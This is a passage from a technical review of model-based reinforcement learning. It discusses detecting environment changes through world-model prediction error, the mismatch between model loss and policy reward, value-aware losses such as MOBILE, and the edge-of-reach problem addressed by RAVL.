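This rule has no parameter to tune, but that also means an operator can't choose the false-alarm rate. It can also flag rare events as new. If the door has always jammed 2% of the time and the model has learned this correctly, the alarm still goes off at every jam. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee, because KL divergence is not a true distance and normal steps could sometimes violate the inequality.

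### Detection delays and false alarms

They trained agents in a small grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated robots seen through a camera. Then they changed the environments and ran the agents for 300 episodes per change without retraining. In the grid world, the door stopped opening, lava appeared or the movement controls reversed. Changes to the Atari games included invisible cars and a boxer with a disabled arm. The robots got longer limbs, noisy observations, or different friction or joint damping.

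The main baseline was RIQN, from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021). It uses an ensemble to predict each feature of the observation and keeps a running sum of how far the error exceeds a cutoff, set at the error's normal level plus a margin. The sum helps detect small, lasting changes. If the error exceeds the cutoff by 0.5 at every step, the sum reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after ten steps. The other baseline, PP-Mare, decodes the latent state into one image before the model receives the real image and another afterwards, then compares the two decoded images pixel by pixel. Both baselines need tuning.

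The table shows the average delay in steps for a selection of changes, with the AUC in brackets.

| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | ≤ 0.01 (≥ 0.99) | 2.3 (≥ 0.99) | 2.9 (0.94) |
| Kangaroo: hardest difficulty | ≤ 0.01 (≥ 0.99) | 42.5 (≥ 0.99) | 94.2 (≥ 0.99) |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 (0.71) | 22.5 (0.61) | 347.5 (0.51) |
| Cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 (0.80) | 45.4 (0.53) | 6.2 (0.92) |
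| Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 112.9 (0.51) | 52.9 (0.42) | 103.0 (0.49) |

The KL bound did very well on obvious visual changes and less well on physical ones. On Kangaroo, all three methods separated normal from changed steps almost perfectly, but their detection delays ranged from almost nothing to 94 steps because their thresholds were set differently.

In unchanged environments, the KL bound's false-positive rate never exceeded 0.01. RIQN's rate averaged 0.31 on the Atari games and 0.28 on the robots, and reached 0.68 on Cartpole. A high rate makes delays look short, because an alarm that goes off at random on 30% of steps has an average delay of only 2.3 steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may explain RIQN's faster detection on the robots. Even a rate of 0.01, if it applies to each step, would mean a false alarm in almost every 1,000-step episode.

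Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false, because prediction error alone can't distinguish a changed environment from a part of the old one that the agent rarely or never saw in training. One grid-world agent always crossed from left to right during training, so its model never learned what the back of the door looked like. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, the alarm often went off at the sight of the door, which hadn't changed, instead of at the fake goal, and its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides raised the accuracy to 0.91.

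### Emergency stops

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, propose an emergency stop that triggers when the prediction error gets too high. Their agent uses DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. At every step, the model imagines the next 16 steps, and once those have passed, the agent computes the average error:

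$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \lvert \hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert$$

where $\hat x$ is the predicted observation and $x$ the real one. The agent calculates the same average for the reward. Looking further ahead gives small errors time to grow, but it also delays the alarm. The first average to include a changed step contains 15 normal ones, so the signal may take up to 16 steps to build up fully.

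- On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the smoothed error stayed at or below about 2 until gravity rose by 50%. The robot then fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall.
- A simulated arm was holding a ball in place when one joint's gear ratio tripled. The error went from about 0.4 to 1.0.
- A real 600-gram quadcopter was flying around a small square when somebody hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had recovered its balance.

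The arm example shows why it is hard to choose a single threshold. The arm's error had already peaked at about 1.5 while it was picking up the ball normally. A threshold of 0.8 would have caught the fault but also stopped the robot during normal work, and a threshold of 1.6 would have missed the fault. Domberg and Schildbach show that the error rises after each of these changes, but they don't report a calibrated threshold or a false-alarm rate.

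They also warn that prediction error does not directly measure safety. For a car, an error in sideways position may matter far more than the same error in forward position. Stopping isn't always safe, since a quadcopter that cuts its motors falls. Haider and colleagues likewise say that an alarm needs a suitable fallback, such as handing control to a human.

### Telling C from D after the action

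After the agent acts, prediction error distinguishes C from D, which no signal computed before the action could do. In the table, the alarm threshold applies to the square root of the standardised error. A threshold of 2.58 gives a 1% false-alarm rate per step if the model's Gaussian predictions are right.

| Case | Square root of the standardised error | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | Varies, typically about 1 | On 1% of visits |
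| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 2.5 | No |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0 | No |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful | 30 | Yes |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 3 | Yes |

The alarm goes off at D and not at C, but it also goes off at E, which is harmless, and narrowly misses B, which is harmful.

The alarm can go off only after the agent visits D. If the mistake is a stumble, the agent can recover, avoid the state in future and add the transition to its data. If the action sends a robot down a staircase, the alarm is correct but too late. Irreversible actions require a warning beforehand. A planner can penalize novelty before it acts, as in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), but at that point C and D still look the same.

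The absence of an alarm at C shows only that the model's predictions are accurate there. Domberg and Schildbach assume that where the model has a high error, the policy is also unreliable, since both learned from the same data. But the policy can also be unreliable where the error is low. The model may correctly predict how a robot falls from an unfamiliar position even though the policy hasn't learned how to prevent the fall. The policy's own uncertainty doesn't give much warning either. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the randomness of its action choices was only weakly related to the model's surprise.

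### Models that keep learning

An alarm can also trigger retraining. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) tracks a rolling mean and standard deviation of the model's errors in predicting observations and rewards. If either error is more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent starts retraining its model and policy on new data. A model car moved from simulation to a real track drove jerkily and crashed at first, then stabilised after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes. A simulated ANYmal robot with weakened motors in one leg took about 5,000 steps to walk steadily again, although in one run the retraining never settled.

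They then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car began to spin out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely moved. The error in angular velocity had a clear peak, but averaging over all the variables probably hid it. Monitoring each variable separately would have caught it, but with 20 independent variables and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, 18% of normal steps would set off at least one alarm.

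A rolling baseline can also adapt to the fault it should detect. A sudden jump in error stands out because most of the window still holds old values. But if the error has risen linearly for the whole window, the latest value is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, however steep the rise. A slowly wearing joint might therefore never trigger a three-standard-deviation alarm. A fixed baseline from before deployment would eventually catch the wear, but it would also keep flagging changes the agent has already adapted to.

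Retraining the model causes a similar problem. As the model learns the new dynamics, its error falls even if the policy still performs badly, because the model now predicts the failures well. Domberg and Schildbach therefore also watch the reward and several training measures before treating the agent as recovered.

### Changes that the latent state hides

Monitoring a latent model has a further weakness because the real image affects the comparison only through the encoder. If the encoder ignores a new object, or gives it the same code as a familiar one, the imagined and observed latent states can match even though the world has changed. PP-Mare doesn't solve this, because both images it compares come from the model's decoder, not the camera.

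The stiff-jointed quadruped might be an example, because the KL bound did no better than chance there. But RIQN, which does not use the latent state, did no better, so the change may have been hard to see. Comparing the real image with a decoded one would reveal some of what the encoder leaves out, but would also raise alarms for shadows and other details that don't affect the task.

Some changes are easier to detect without a dynamics model. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) detect changes using only the average of the observations in an episode and a measure of their similarity to the training data. They report that this method matches or beats more complex detectors with about 600 times less computation. Such a detector can alert an operator to a change, but it does not identify which of the model's predictions are now wrong.

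## Why model loss can be a poor guide to policy performance

Training makes a dynamics model better at predicting the next state on average, but a policy needs the model to rank actions correctly in the states where it has to choose. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this gap objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They found that a model's likelihood was often only weakly correlated with the reward a controller earned by using it. In one experiment, they cut the reward by 44% without worsening the likelihood.

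### Likelihood and reward across thousands of models

Lambert and colleagues used PETS, the planning method that Chua and colleagues introduced with their probabilistic ensembles. At each step, PETS searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over the next 25 or 30 steps, takes the first action, and plans again, so it needs no trained policy.

They collected 1,000 Cartpole models and 2,400 HalfCheetah models from PETS training. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood on three kinds of data:

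- Expert data came from high-reward episodes (2,400 transitions on Cartpole and 3,000 on HalfCheetah).
- On-policy data came from the end of a PETS run that had solved the task (3,780 and 90,900 transitions).
- The third kind covered the whole space of states and actions. On Cartpole, it was an even grid of 16,807 points, which is seven values for each of four state variables and one action. On HalfCheetah, it was 200,000 random points.

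| Data used to measure likelihood | Correlation with reward, Cartpole | Correlation with reward, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

If these are ordinary Pearson correlations, even the highest accounts for only about 35% of the variation in reward. Lambert and colleagues say the link between likelihood and reward breaks down as the data covers more than expert behaviour. That fits Cartpole but not HalfCheetah, where expert data gave the lowest of the three correlations. They connect the two-peaked pattern in the HalfCheetah expert data to early trials in which the robot got into a position it could not recover from.

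Some of the weak correlation on Cartpole is probably harmless, because a more accurate model can't raise the reward of a controller that already earns the maximum. In a separate PETS run, the reward reached its maximum of about 180 well before the model's loss reached its minimum.

Lower loss can also come with lower reward. Lambert and colleagues trained Cartpole models on the grid data and tested the controller after each pass through the data. With probabilistic models, the reward rose to a high level and later fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given a worse controller. The models' loss on on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so measuring loss on the states the controller visits could have given a warning, at least on this simple task.

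How one measures the loss also matters. Validation usually uses batches of shuffled transitions, and a single outlier can dominate a batch. When Lambert and colleagues used batches of consecutive steps from one trajectory instead, the correlation with reward rose slightly.

### Lowering the reward without raising the loss

Lambert and colleagues tested whether a model with a good likelihood can still produce a bad controller. They started with a Cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on its on-policy validation data. They changed only the last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. They used an evolutionary search (CMA-ES) to look for changes that lowered the controller's reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped.

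The average reward over five trials fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The actions planned with the two models along an expert trajectory looked similar except for a peak at step 25.

Such models therefore exist very close to good ones, and likelihood does not distinguish the two. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces them, because ordinary training does not search for ways to lower the reward. The validation data also came from before the change, so it may not have covered the states that the damaged controller visited.

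### A small error beside a cliff

Case E shows half of the reason model loss can be a poor guide to policy performance. The model is off by 3, but only in a quantity that doesn't affect reward, so the error changes neither the ranking of actions nor the return. Eliminating the error would lower the model's loss without improving the policy.

Conversely, a small error can change the best action. Suppose a robot stands near a cliff whose edge is at position 10. Landing between 9.5 and 10 is worth 10, landing further back is worth 5, and landing beyond the edge is worth 0. A short step takes the robot to 8.5, and a long step takes it over the edge to 10.1.

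This invented example compares two models on 1,000 held-out transitions, ten of which are long steps at the edge. The precise model is off by 0.1 on ordinary transitions, including short steps, and by 0.2 on the long steps, which it predicts will end at 9.9. The rough model is off by 0.5 on ordinary transitions but by only 0.05 on the long steps, which it predicts will end at 10.05.

| | Precise model | Rough model |
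|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.010 | 0.248 |
| Predicted value of the short step | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted value of the long step | 10 | 0 |
| Action chosen | Long step | Short step |
| Real value of that action | 0 | 5 |

The precise model has an average loss 24 times lower, and it sends the robot over the cliff.

A penalty proportional to the true prediction error would not necessarily help. With a weight of 1, the long step would still score higher under the precise model, by 9.8 to 4.9. The weight would have to exceed 50 to reverse the choice, and the harmless error at E would then reduce the policy's score by more than 150. MOPO's theory accounts for this by multiplying the error by $L_v$, the steepest slope of the value function, but that slope is infinite at a cliff edge.

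Missing data is not to blame here, since the held-out set includes the long steps.

Irrelevant data can also slow learning. In another Cartpole experiment, Lambert and colleagues added between 200 and 20,000 transitions of random behaviour to the model's training set. The controller took somewhat longer to learn with more of this data. They attribute the delay to the model having to fit transitions that don't matter for the task.

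### Compounding error over a rollout

One-step loss also leaves out how errors grow when the model predicts from its own predictions. Suppose the model is off by at most $\epsilon$ on real states, and that one step in the model can multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$. If the imagined and real trajectories start together and take the same actions, the distance between them after $k$ steps is at most

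$$e_k \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{k-1})$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, this limit is 0.10 for $L = 0.9$, 0.50 for $L = 1$ and 11.6 for $L = 1.1$. The one-step loss is informative about $\epsilon$ but not about $L$, so two models with the same loss can have very different errors after 50 steps.

Jiang points out that this is hard to square with theory, in which the error of a model-based estimate of the return grows only in proportion to the horizon. Let $\hat V^\pi$ be the policy's value function inside the model and $d^\pi$ the discounted share of its real steps at each state and action. Then

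$$\hat\eta[\pi] - \eta[\pi] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\big[\hat V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\hat V^\pi(s')\big]\Big]$$

This is the counterpart of MOPO's telescoping lemma, with real states in place of imagined ones and the model's value function in place of the true one. If the model overestimates the next state's value by 0.05 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, it overestimates the return by 4.95. The errors add up without compounding. Jiang notes that almost every algorithm that learns from single transitions, with or without a model, accumulates error at least this fast. When the aim is to find a good policy, the error of popular model-free methods often grows with the square of the horizon.

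Jiang argues that learned models have a poor reputation because they are trained to minimise the wrong one-step error. The theory requires a small total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics. Maximum likelihood can achieve that with enough data, provided the true dynamics are among the candidate models. But many deep learning models predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its squared distance from the real one. A small squared distance does not imply a small total variation distance, and a model of raw images may generate pictures that the real system could never produce.

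Squared error is still a sound choice if $\hat V^\pi$ is smooth in the sense used by the Wasserstein version of MOPO's theory. Linear control problems with quadratic costs satisfy this condition, but the cliff does not. A model with $L = 1.1$ may also fail it in practice, because tiny differences between states grow large and can make its value function very steep.

Jiang's condition is somewhat encouraging for offline learning because, unlike MOPO's assumption about the *true* value function, it concerns the value function in the learned model, which the agent has in full and could examine or deliberately make smoother.

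One-step loss does give a guarantee, but a weak one. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound based on the average KL divergence $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the true and learned dynamics, which is what maximum likelihood reduces. For the policy that collected the data, it is

$$\big|\hat\eta[\pi]-\eta[\pi]\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

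With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the average divergence would have to be about 0.0000005 to guarantee an estimate within 10 points of the real return. For policies other than the one that collected the data, the bound has an extra term for their distance from that policy, as in Janner and colleagues' bound for MBPO.

### Predicting rewards instead of states

If only the reward matters, one alternative is to train the model to predict rewards and ignore whether its states are right. Jiang studies a simplified version of this approach, often called the MuZero loss after the game-playing system. Training starts from a logged state, replays the logged actions in the model, and compares the predicted rewards, but not the predicted states, with the logged ones.

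Jiang constructs two problems in which this loss fails. In the first, an opening move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, while going right gives 0 in A and 1 in C. A wrong model predicts that the opening move always leads to a state B, where both actions give 0.5.

Suppose the logged actions are random. The true model samples A or C independently of the logged episode, so its predicted reward is wrong by 1 half the time and its average squared error is 0.5. The wrong model always predicts 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. The wrong model would therefore have the lower loss even with unlimited data. A policy that goes left in A and right in C earns 1, but the wrong model predicts that it earns 0.5.

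The second problem is deterministic. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and the reward depends only on the last action, with 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model is identical except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right at every step. An episode of random actions follows that sequence with probability $2^{-H}$, which for 30 steps is less than one in a billion. Until the sequence appears in the data, the wrong model has the same loss as the correct one. A policy optimized in the wrong model would go right at every step and receive 0 instead of the predicted 100.

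These counterexamples apply to the MuZero loss, not to prediction losses in general. In the second problem, the wrong model predicts a separate state for each history of actions, while the real environment goes to the same state whatever the agent does. Maximum likelihood compares predicted states with real ones, so it would reveal the mistake with far less data. Jiang also mentions work showing that the MuZero loss may be justified in linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

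### Weighting model errors by their effect on value

A better response to objective mismatch is to keep checking predictions but give more weight to the errors that matter. Lambert and colleagues tried this by reducing a training point's weight exponentially with its distance from an expert trajectory:

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

Here $d^*$ is the distance and $c$ is a constant. On Cartpole, reweighting improved the reward when the training set was small but made results more variable when it was large. Training only on points very close to the expert trajectory lowered the reward, because the controller inevitably strayed a little, into states where the model was unreliable. The method also requires the best trajectory in advance, which makes it impractical for a new task.

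Weighting each data point by its reward would fit the model mainly to points near the goal and neglect the states that lead to it. Weighting by a value function avoids this problem because value includes future rewards.

Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains the model to get the value of the next state right. For a set $\mathcal V$ of possible value functions, the loss at a state and action is

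$$\ell(s,a) = \sup_{V\in\mathcal V}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\big[V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big|$$

This has the same form as the distance in MOPO's proof, but here it trains the model instead of penalising the policy. If $\mathcal V$ contains only the true value function, the loss at E is zero. In the cliff example, the precise model has a loss of 10 on each long step and the rough model has none. If the errors on ordinary transitions never change the value, the average loss is 0.1 for the precise model and 0 for the rough one, so the loss now ranks the two models correctly.

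Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on objective mismatch and found that this kind of approach, which they call value equivalence, was the most common. Other approaches correct for the difference between the training data and the states the policy visits, treat model and policy learning as a single inference problem, or train the model directly through the planner.

However, the agent has only an estimate of the true value function, and that estimate changes as the policy learns. Suppose the agent has never seen the robot fall and its estimate assigns a value of 10 to landing at 10.1. The precise model's loss on the long step would then be zero, so training would not correct the prediction and the policy would keep choosing the long step. A wrong value function can therefore hide the model error that this loss is meant to detect, whereas ordinary prediction loss would still include the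 error of 0.2.

A larger set $\mathcal V$ protects against this, because the model must then be accurate for many value functions. But each added function is another requirement the model has to meet. If $\mathcal V$ contains every bounded function, the loss is total variation again and counts E in full. The choice of $\mathcal V$ is therefore a guess about which value functions the agent might need. A change of task can also make that guess wrong, as it would for a HalfCheetah model trained only for the value of running and then used to learn jumping.

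### MOBILE

The same idea can improve the uncertainty penalty without changing how the model learns. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces MOBILE, which penalises disagreement among the models' value estimates instead of their next-state predictions.

For each model $i$ in the ensemble, the agent computes a Bellman backup, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the predicted next state:

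$$\hat T_i Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p_i,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

The uncertainty estimate is the inconsistency among these backups. With the standard deviation as its measure, the penalised target for the value function is

$$y(s,a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\hat T_i Q(s,a) \;-\; \beta\;\mathrm{std}_i\big[\hat T_i Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

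At E, the models disagree about an irrelevant quantity but agree about value, so the penalty is zero if $Q$ has learned to ignore that quantity. At the cliff, the models nearly agree about position but disagree about value. For example, if five models predict that the long step will end at 9.80, 9.90, 9.95, 10.05 and 10.10, three of these positions are worth 10 and two are worth 0. The table ignores discounting and uses a penalty weight of 1.

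| Penalty | Long step, average value | Size of penalty | Long step, penalised value | Short step | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Long step |
| Disagreement about the next state | 6 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5 | Long step |
| Disagreement about value | 6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5 | Short step |

(The models agree on the value of the short step, and any disagreement about its position is too small to matter here.)

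The MOBILE paper describes penalties on next-state uncertainty, such as MOPO's, as loose bounds on the Bellman error, the difference between the backups under the learned and true dynamics. It reports that MOBILE's estimate of this error was significantly closer to the true value than the alternatives it tested, and that MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most D4RL and NeoRL tasks. The first result is more direct evidence that the estimate improved. We can't tell from the scores alone whether better detection of model errors caused the gain, but testing MOBILE with the true dynamics is one way to investigate that.

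MOBILE still depends on disagreement between the models. At D, they all make the same error, so their Bellman backups are nearly the same and the penalty is close to zero.

The penalty also depends on $Q$. If $Q$ wrongly gives a value of 10 to positions beyond the cliff edge, all five backups are 10 and the penalty is zero, even though the models still disagree slightly about the position. Comparing the penalty with the true Bellman error would not reveal this problem, because the Bellman error uses the same $Q$ and is also zero there.

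Sampling adds further error in noisy environments, because the agent usually has to estimate the average inside each backup from a limited number of predicted next states. If the value of the next state has a standard deviation of 4, backups based on one sample each will differ by about that much even when all the models are identical and correct. With 100 samples each, the spread falls to 0.4. Too few samples would therefore bring back the false alarm at A.

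### Value disagreement from a single model

Filos and colleagues (2021) show in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* that an agent can measure disagreement about value without an ensemble. It estimates the same state's value several times, each time letting the model run for a different number of steps $k$ before using the learned value function $V$:

$$\hat V_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_k)\big]$$

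If the model and the value function are both right, the value estimate is the same for any number of model steps $k$. Suppose the estimate is 50 with no model steps, 48 after one step and 30 after five. At least one of the two must be wrong, but we can't tell which from these estimates. Filos and colleagues use the discrepancy among the estimates as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

The signal is most useful when the value function has learned from real experience, because it then provides an independent check on the model. If the agent has trained its value function to convergence entirely inside the model, all the estimates agree by construction. At D, the value function would then have the same error as the model, and the inconsistency would be zero.

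## Why penalised methods fail when the model is perfect

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model in offline model-based methods with the true simulator, and most of the scores on Hopper and Walker2d collapsed. If model errors were what limited these methods, training in a perfect model should have given the best policies. The paper traces the failure to short rollouts, which leave the value function untrained in some of the states it has to evaluate.

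### Replacing the learned model with the simulator

MOPO and MOBILE both train soft actor-critic on short imagined rollouts and differ mainly in their penalties. When the true simulator replaces the learned model, there is no uncertainty to penalise, so both penalties are zero and one set of runs tests both methods.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same procedure, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
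| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 ± 17.6 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 ± 11.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 ± 32.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 ± 6.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 ± 1.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 ± 1.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 ± 2.1 |

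The average falls from 96.7 to 38.5. The scores in the first column come from the MOBILE paper, so the two columns use different implementations. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an independent run of MOBILE scored 81.0 on Walker2d medium, compared with the published 87.7. This difference is too small to explain a fall to 7.2.

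HalfCheetah scores hardly change on two of the three datasets, but the paper reports the same score and spread for both, which may be a copying error. The result is still plausible, because removing the penalty in MOPO's tests also made no difference on HalfCheetah medium-replay with a learned model.

Sims and colleagues say the collapse applies to every method with a dynamics penalty. That claim is too broad, because MOReL as published didn't use soft actor-critic.

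Penalised methods can fail even before the model is perfect. In one experiment on Walker2d medium-expert, the learned model's predictions were blended with those of the true dynamics in different proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though its penalty weight was retuned along the way.

This is consistent with MOPO's theorem, which guarantees an optimal policy when the model and the error estimate are both perfect, but only if training finds the best policy in the model. Training with short rollouts did not find that policy.

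### States that rollouts reach too late

Soft actor-critic learns its value function from updates of the form

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

This omits a term that rewards randomness in the policy. The update changes the value at $s$ using a target that includes the value at $s'$. Training corrects the value at $s'$ only if another transition starts there.

A made-up example, a corridor with four rooms, shows what can go wrong. In rooms 1, 2 and 3, the agent can stay and earn 1 per step, or move right and earn nothing. Room 4 is a dead end with no reward, so its value is 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying forever in any of the first three rooms is worth 100. The dataset contains only rooms 1 and 2, rollouts last two steps, and the model is perfect.

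1. A rollout from room 1 can go to room 2 and then room 3. A rollout from room 2 can go to room 3 and then room 4.
2. Room 3 is the last state of the first rollout but the middle state of the second. The agent therefore gets to act in room 3, and training can correct its value.
3. Room 4 can only be the last state. The agent never acts there, so its value is whatever the network happens to output, say 120.
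4. The target for moving right from room 3 is $0 + 0.99 \times 120 = 118.8$, which beats the 100 for staying.
5. The error spreads backwards. Moving right now looks worth 117.6 from room 2 and 116.4 from room 1, so the policy walks to the dead end from every room and earns nothing.

Sims and colleagues call a state like room 4 **edge-of-reach** because a rollout can reach it on the final step, but no policy can reach it earlier. More rollouts don't help, because none will include an action taken in room 4. If entering room 4 ended the episode, the problem would disappear, since the target would be the reward alone.

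An error of $\epsilon$ in the value of the final state provably contributes $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the value at step $t$ of a $k$-step rollout. With five steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% of the error reaches the first state. One-step rollouts are an extreme case, because the agent acts only in logged states and every new state it reaches has an untrained value.

In the corridor as described, the error stops growing once it reaches room 1. A neural network can make it grow without limit, because raising the value of one state also raises the values of similar states. Suppose the network's value for room 4 is always 5% above its value for room 3. Each update then multiplies the value of moving right from room 3 by $0.99 \times 1.05 = 1.0395$. After 100 updates the value is 48 times its starting value, and after about 470 the value passes $10^{10}$. When Sims and colleagues trained without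 a penalty in a learned model of Walker2d, the values climbed past $10^{10}$.

### Unfamiliar to the model or to the value function

The dynamics model learns from the dataset, while the value function learns mostly from states in which the policy acted during rollouts, so the two are missing different states from their training data.

| State | Familiar to the dynamics model? | Familiar to the value function? | What can go wrong |
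|---|---|---|---|
| A logged state | Yes | Yes | Little, if the policy picks an action like the logged one |
| Outside the dataset, in the middle of many rollouts | No | Yes | The value function learns a wrong prediction thoroughly |
| Outside the dataset, reached only on the last step | No | No | The value is arbitrary, even if the model is right |
| Reached only on the last step, in the true simulator | No errors to find | No | The value is arbitrary |

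Case C is absent from the model's training data, but the model predicts it correctly. If rollouts reach C only on their last step, the policy may still go there because of a value estimate that nobody has checked.

Case D has the opposite problem if it lies in the middle of rollouts. The model is wrong there, and the value function has trained on the wrong outcome thousands of times. Several value functions trained on the same rollouts could all give the same false value.

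A dynamics penalty also doesn't directly detect an untrained value, because the agent computes the penalty for the last state and action in the rollout rather than for the state they lead to. The penalty deters the policy from an edge-of-reach state only if the step into that state appears uncertain.

### Correcting only the untrained values

Sims and colleagues tested their explanation in a two-dimensional world where the state is a position and the action is a displacement, so $s' = s + a$. Rollouts started inside a square four units wide and lasted 10 steps, while full episodes lasted 30. The agent trained in the true dynamics.

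Returns rose for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to target states and actions it had never tried, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on, nothing corrected the overestimated values, and they grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

They then repeated the training with the correct values supplied at the edge-of-reach states. This fully restored performance, although it changed the values at only 0.4% of the states seen in training. This experiment is the best evidence for their explanation because everything else stayed the same. It doesn't show how common such states are for a walking robot, and it can't be used as a practical method because it requires the true values.

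### RAVL

Their practical method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the dynamics penalty and trains an ensemble of $N$ value functions. Each one learns from the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\ldots,N} Q^i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

At states where the value functions have been trained, they should roughly agree, so taking their minimum changes the estimate little. At an edge-of-reach state they have not been trained and tend to differ, so the minimum is low.

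Suppose the value functions' estimates for room 4 are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 120 and standard deviation 20. Soft actor-critic already takes the lower of two estimates. That would average 109 here, so room 4 would still look better than staying in room 3. The lowest of ten estimates would average 89, so the policy would stay in room 3.

RAVL uses ten value functions on every dataset except Hopper medium-expert, where it uses 30. It also adds a term with weight $\eta$ that pushes them apart, since separately trained networks can make the same mistake. In the two-dimensional world, the value functions disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL worked about as well as supplying the correct values.

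Both the minimum and the added term come from EDAC, a method without a dynamics model. EDAC learns from logged actions, so its value functions give differing estimates for any action that the data-collecting policy rarely took. RAVL learns from actions that the current policy takes in the model, so mainly the last states of rollouts are unfamiliar. RAVL's policy can therefore move further from the logged behaviour. On HalfCheetah medium, RAVL with a learned model scored 78.7 and EDAC scored 65.9.

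| Dataset | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 78.7 ± 2.0 | 76.4 ± 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 74.9 ± 2.0 | 77.3 ± 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 102.1 ± 8.0 | 109.3 ± 1.3 |
| Hopper medium | 90.6 ± 11.9 | 101.6 ± 0.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.1 ± 1.1 | 101.1 ± 0.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110.1 ± 1.8 | 107.2 ± 0.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 86.3 ± 1.6 | 101.2 ± 2.3 |
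| Walker2d medium-replay | 83.0 ± 2.5 | 86.4 ± 3.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.5 ± 2.4 | 103.5 ± 1.2 |

RAVL's average is 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with the true dynamics, so it does not collapse. But Sims and colleagues retuned $\eta$ for the true dynamics. On the three Walker2d datasets, they raised it from 10, 10 and 1 to 100, 100 and 200. The method they compared RAVL with could not be adjusted in this way, because its penalty was zero whatever the weight. It is therefore unclear whether RAVL would still work without retuning if the model improved greatly, and an offline agent can't easily retune.

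### Did dynamics penalties help by accident?

RAVL has no dynamics penalty, yet with learned models it averages 77.3 over all twelve D4RL datasets, close to MOBILE's 80.0. Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties had accidentally been protecting the policy mainly from edge-of-reach states rather than from model errors.

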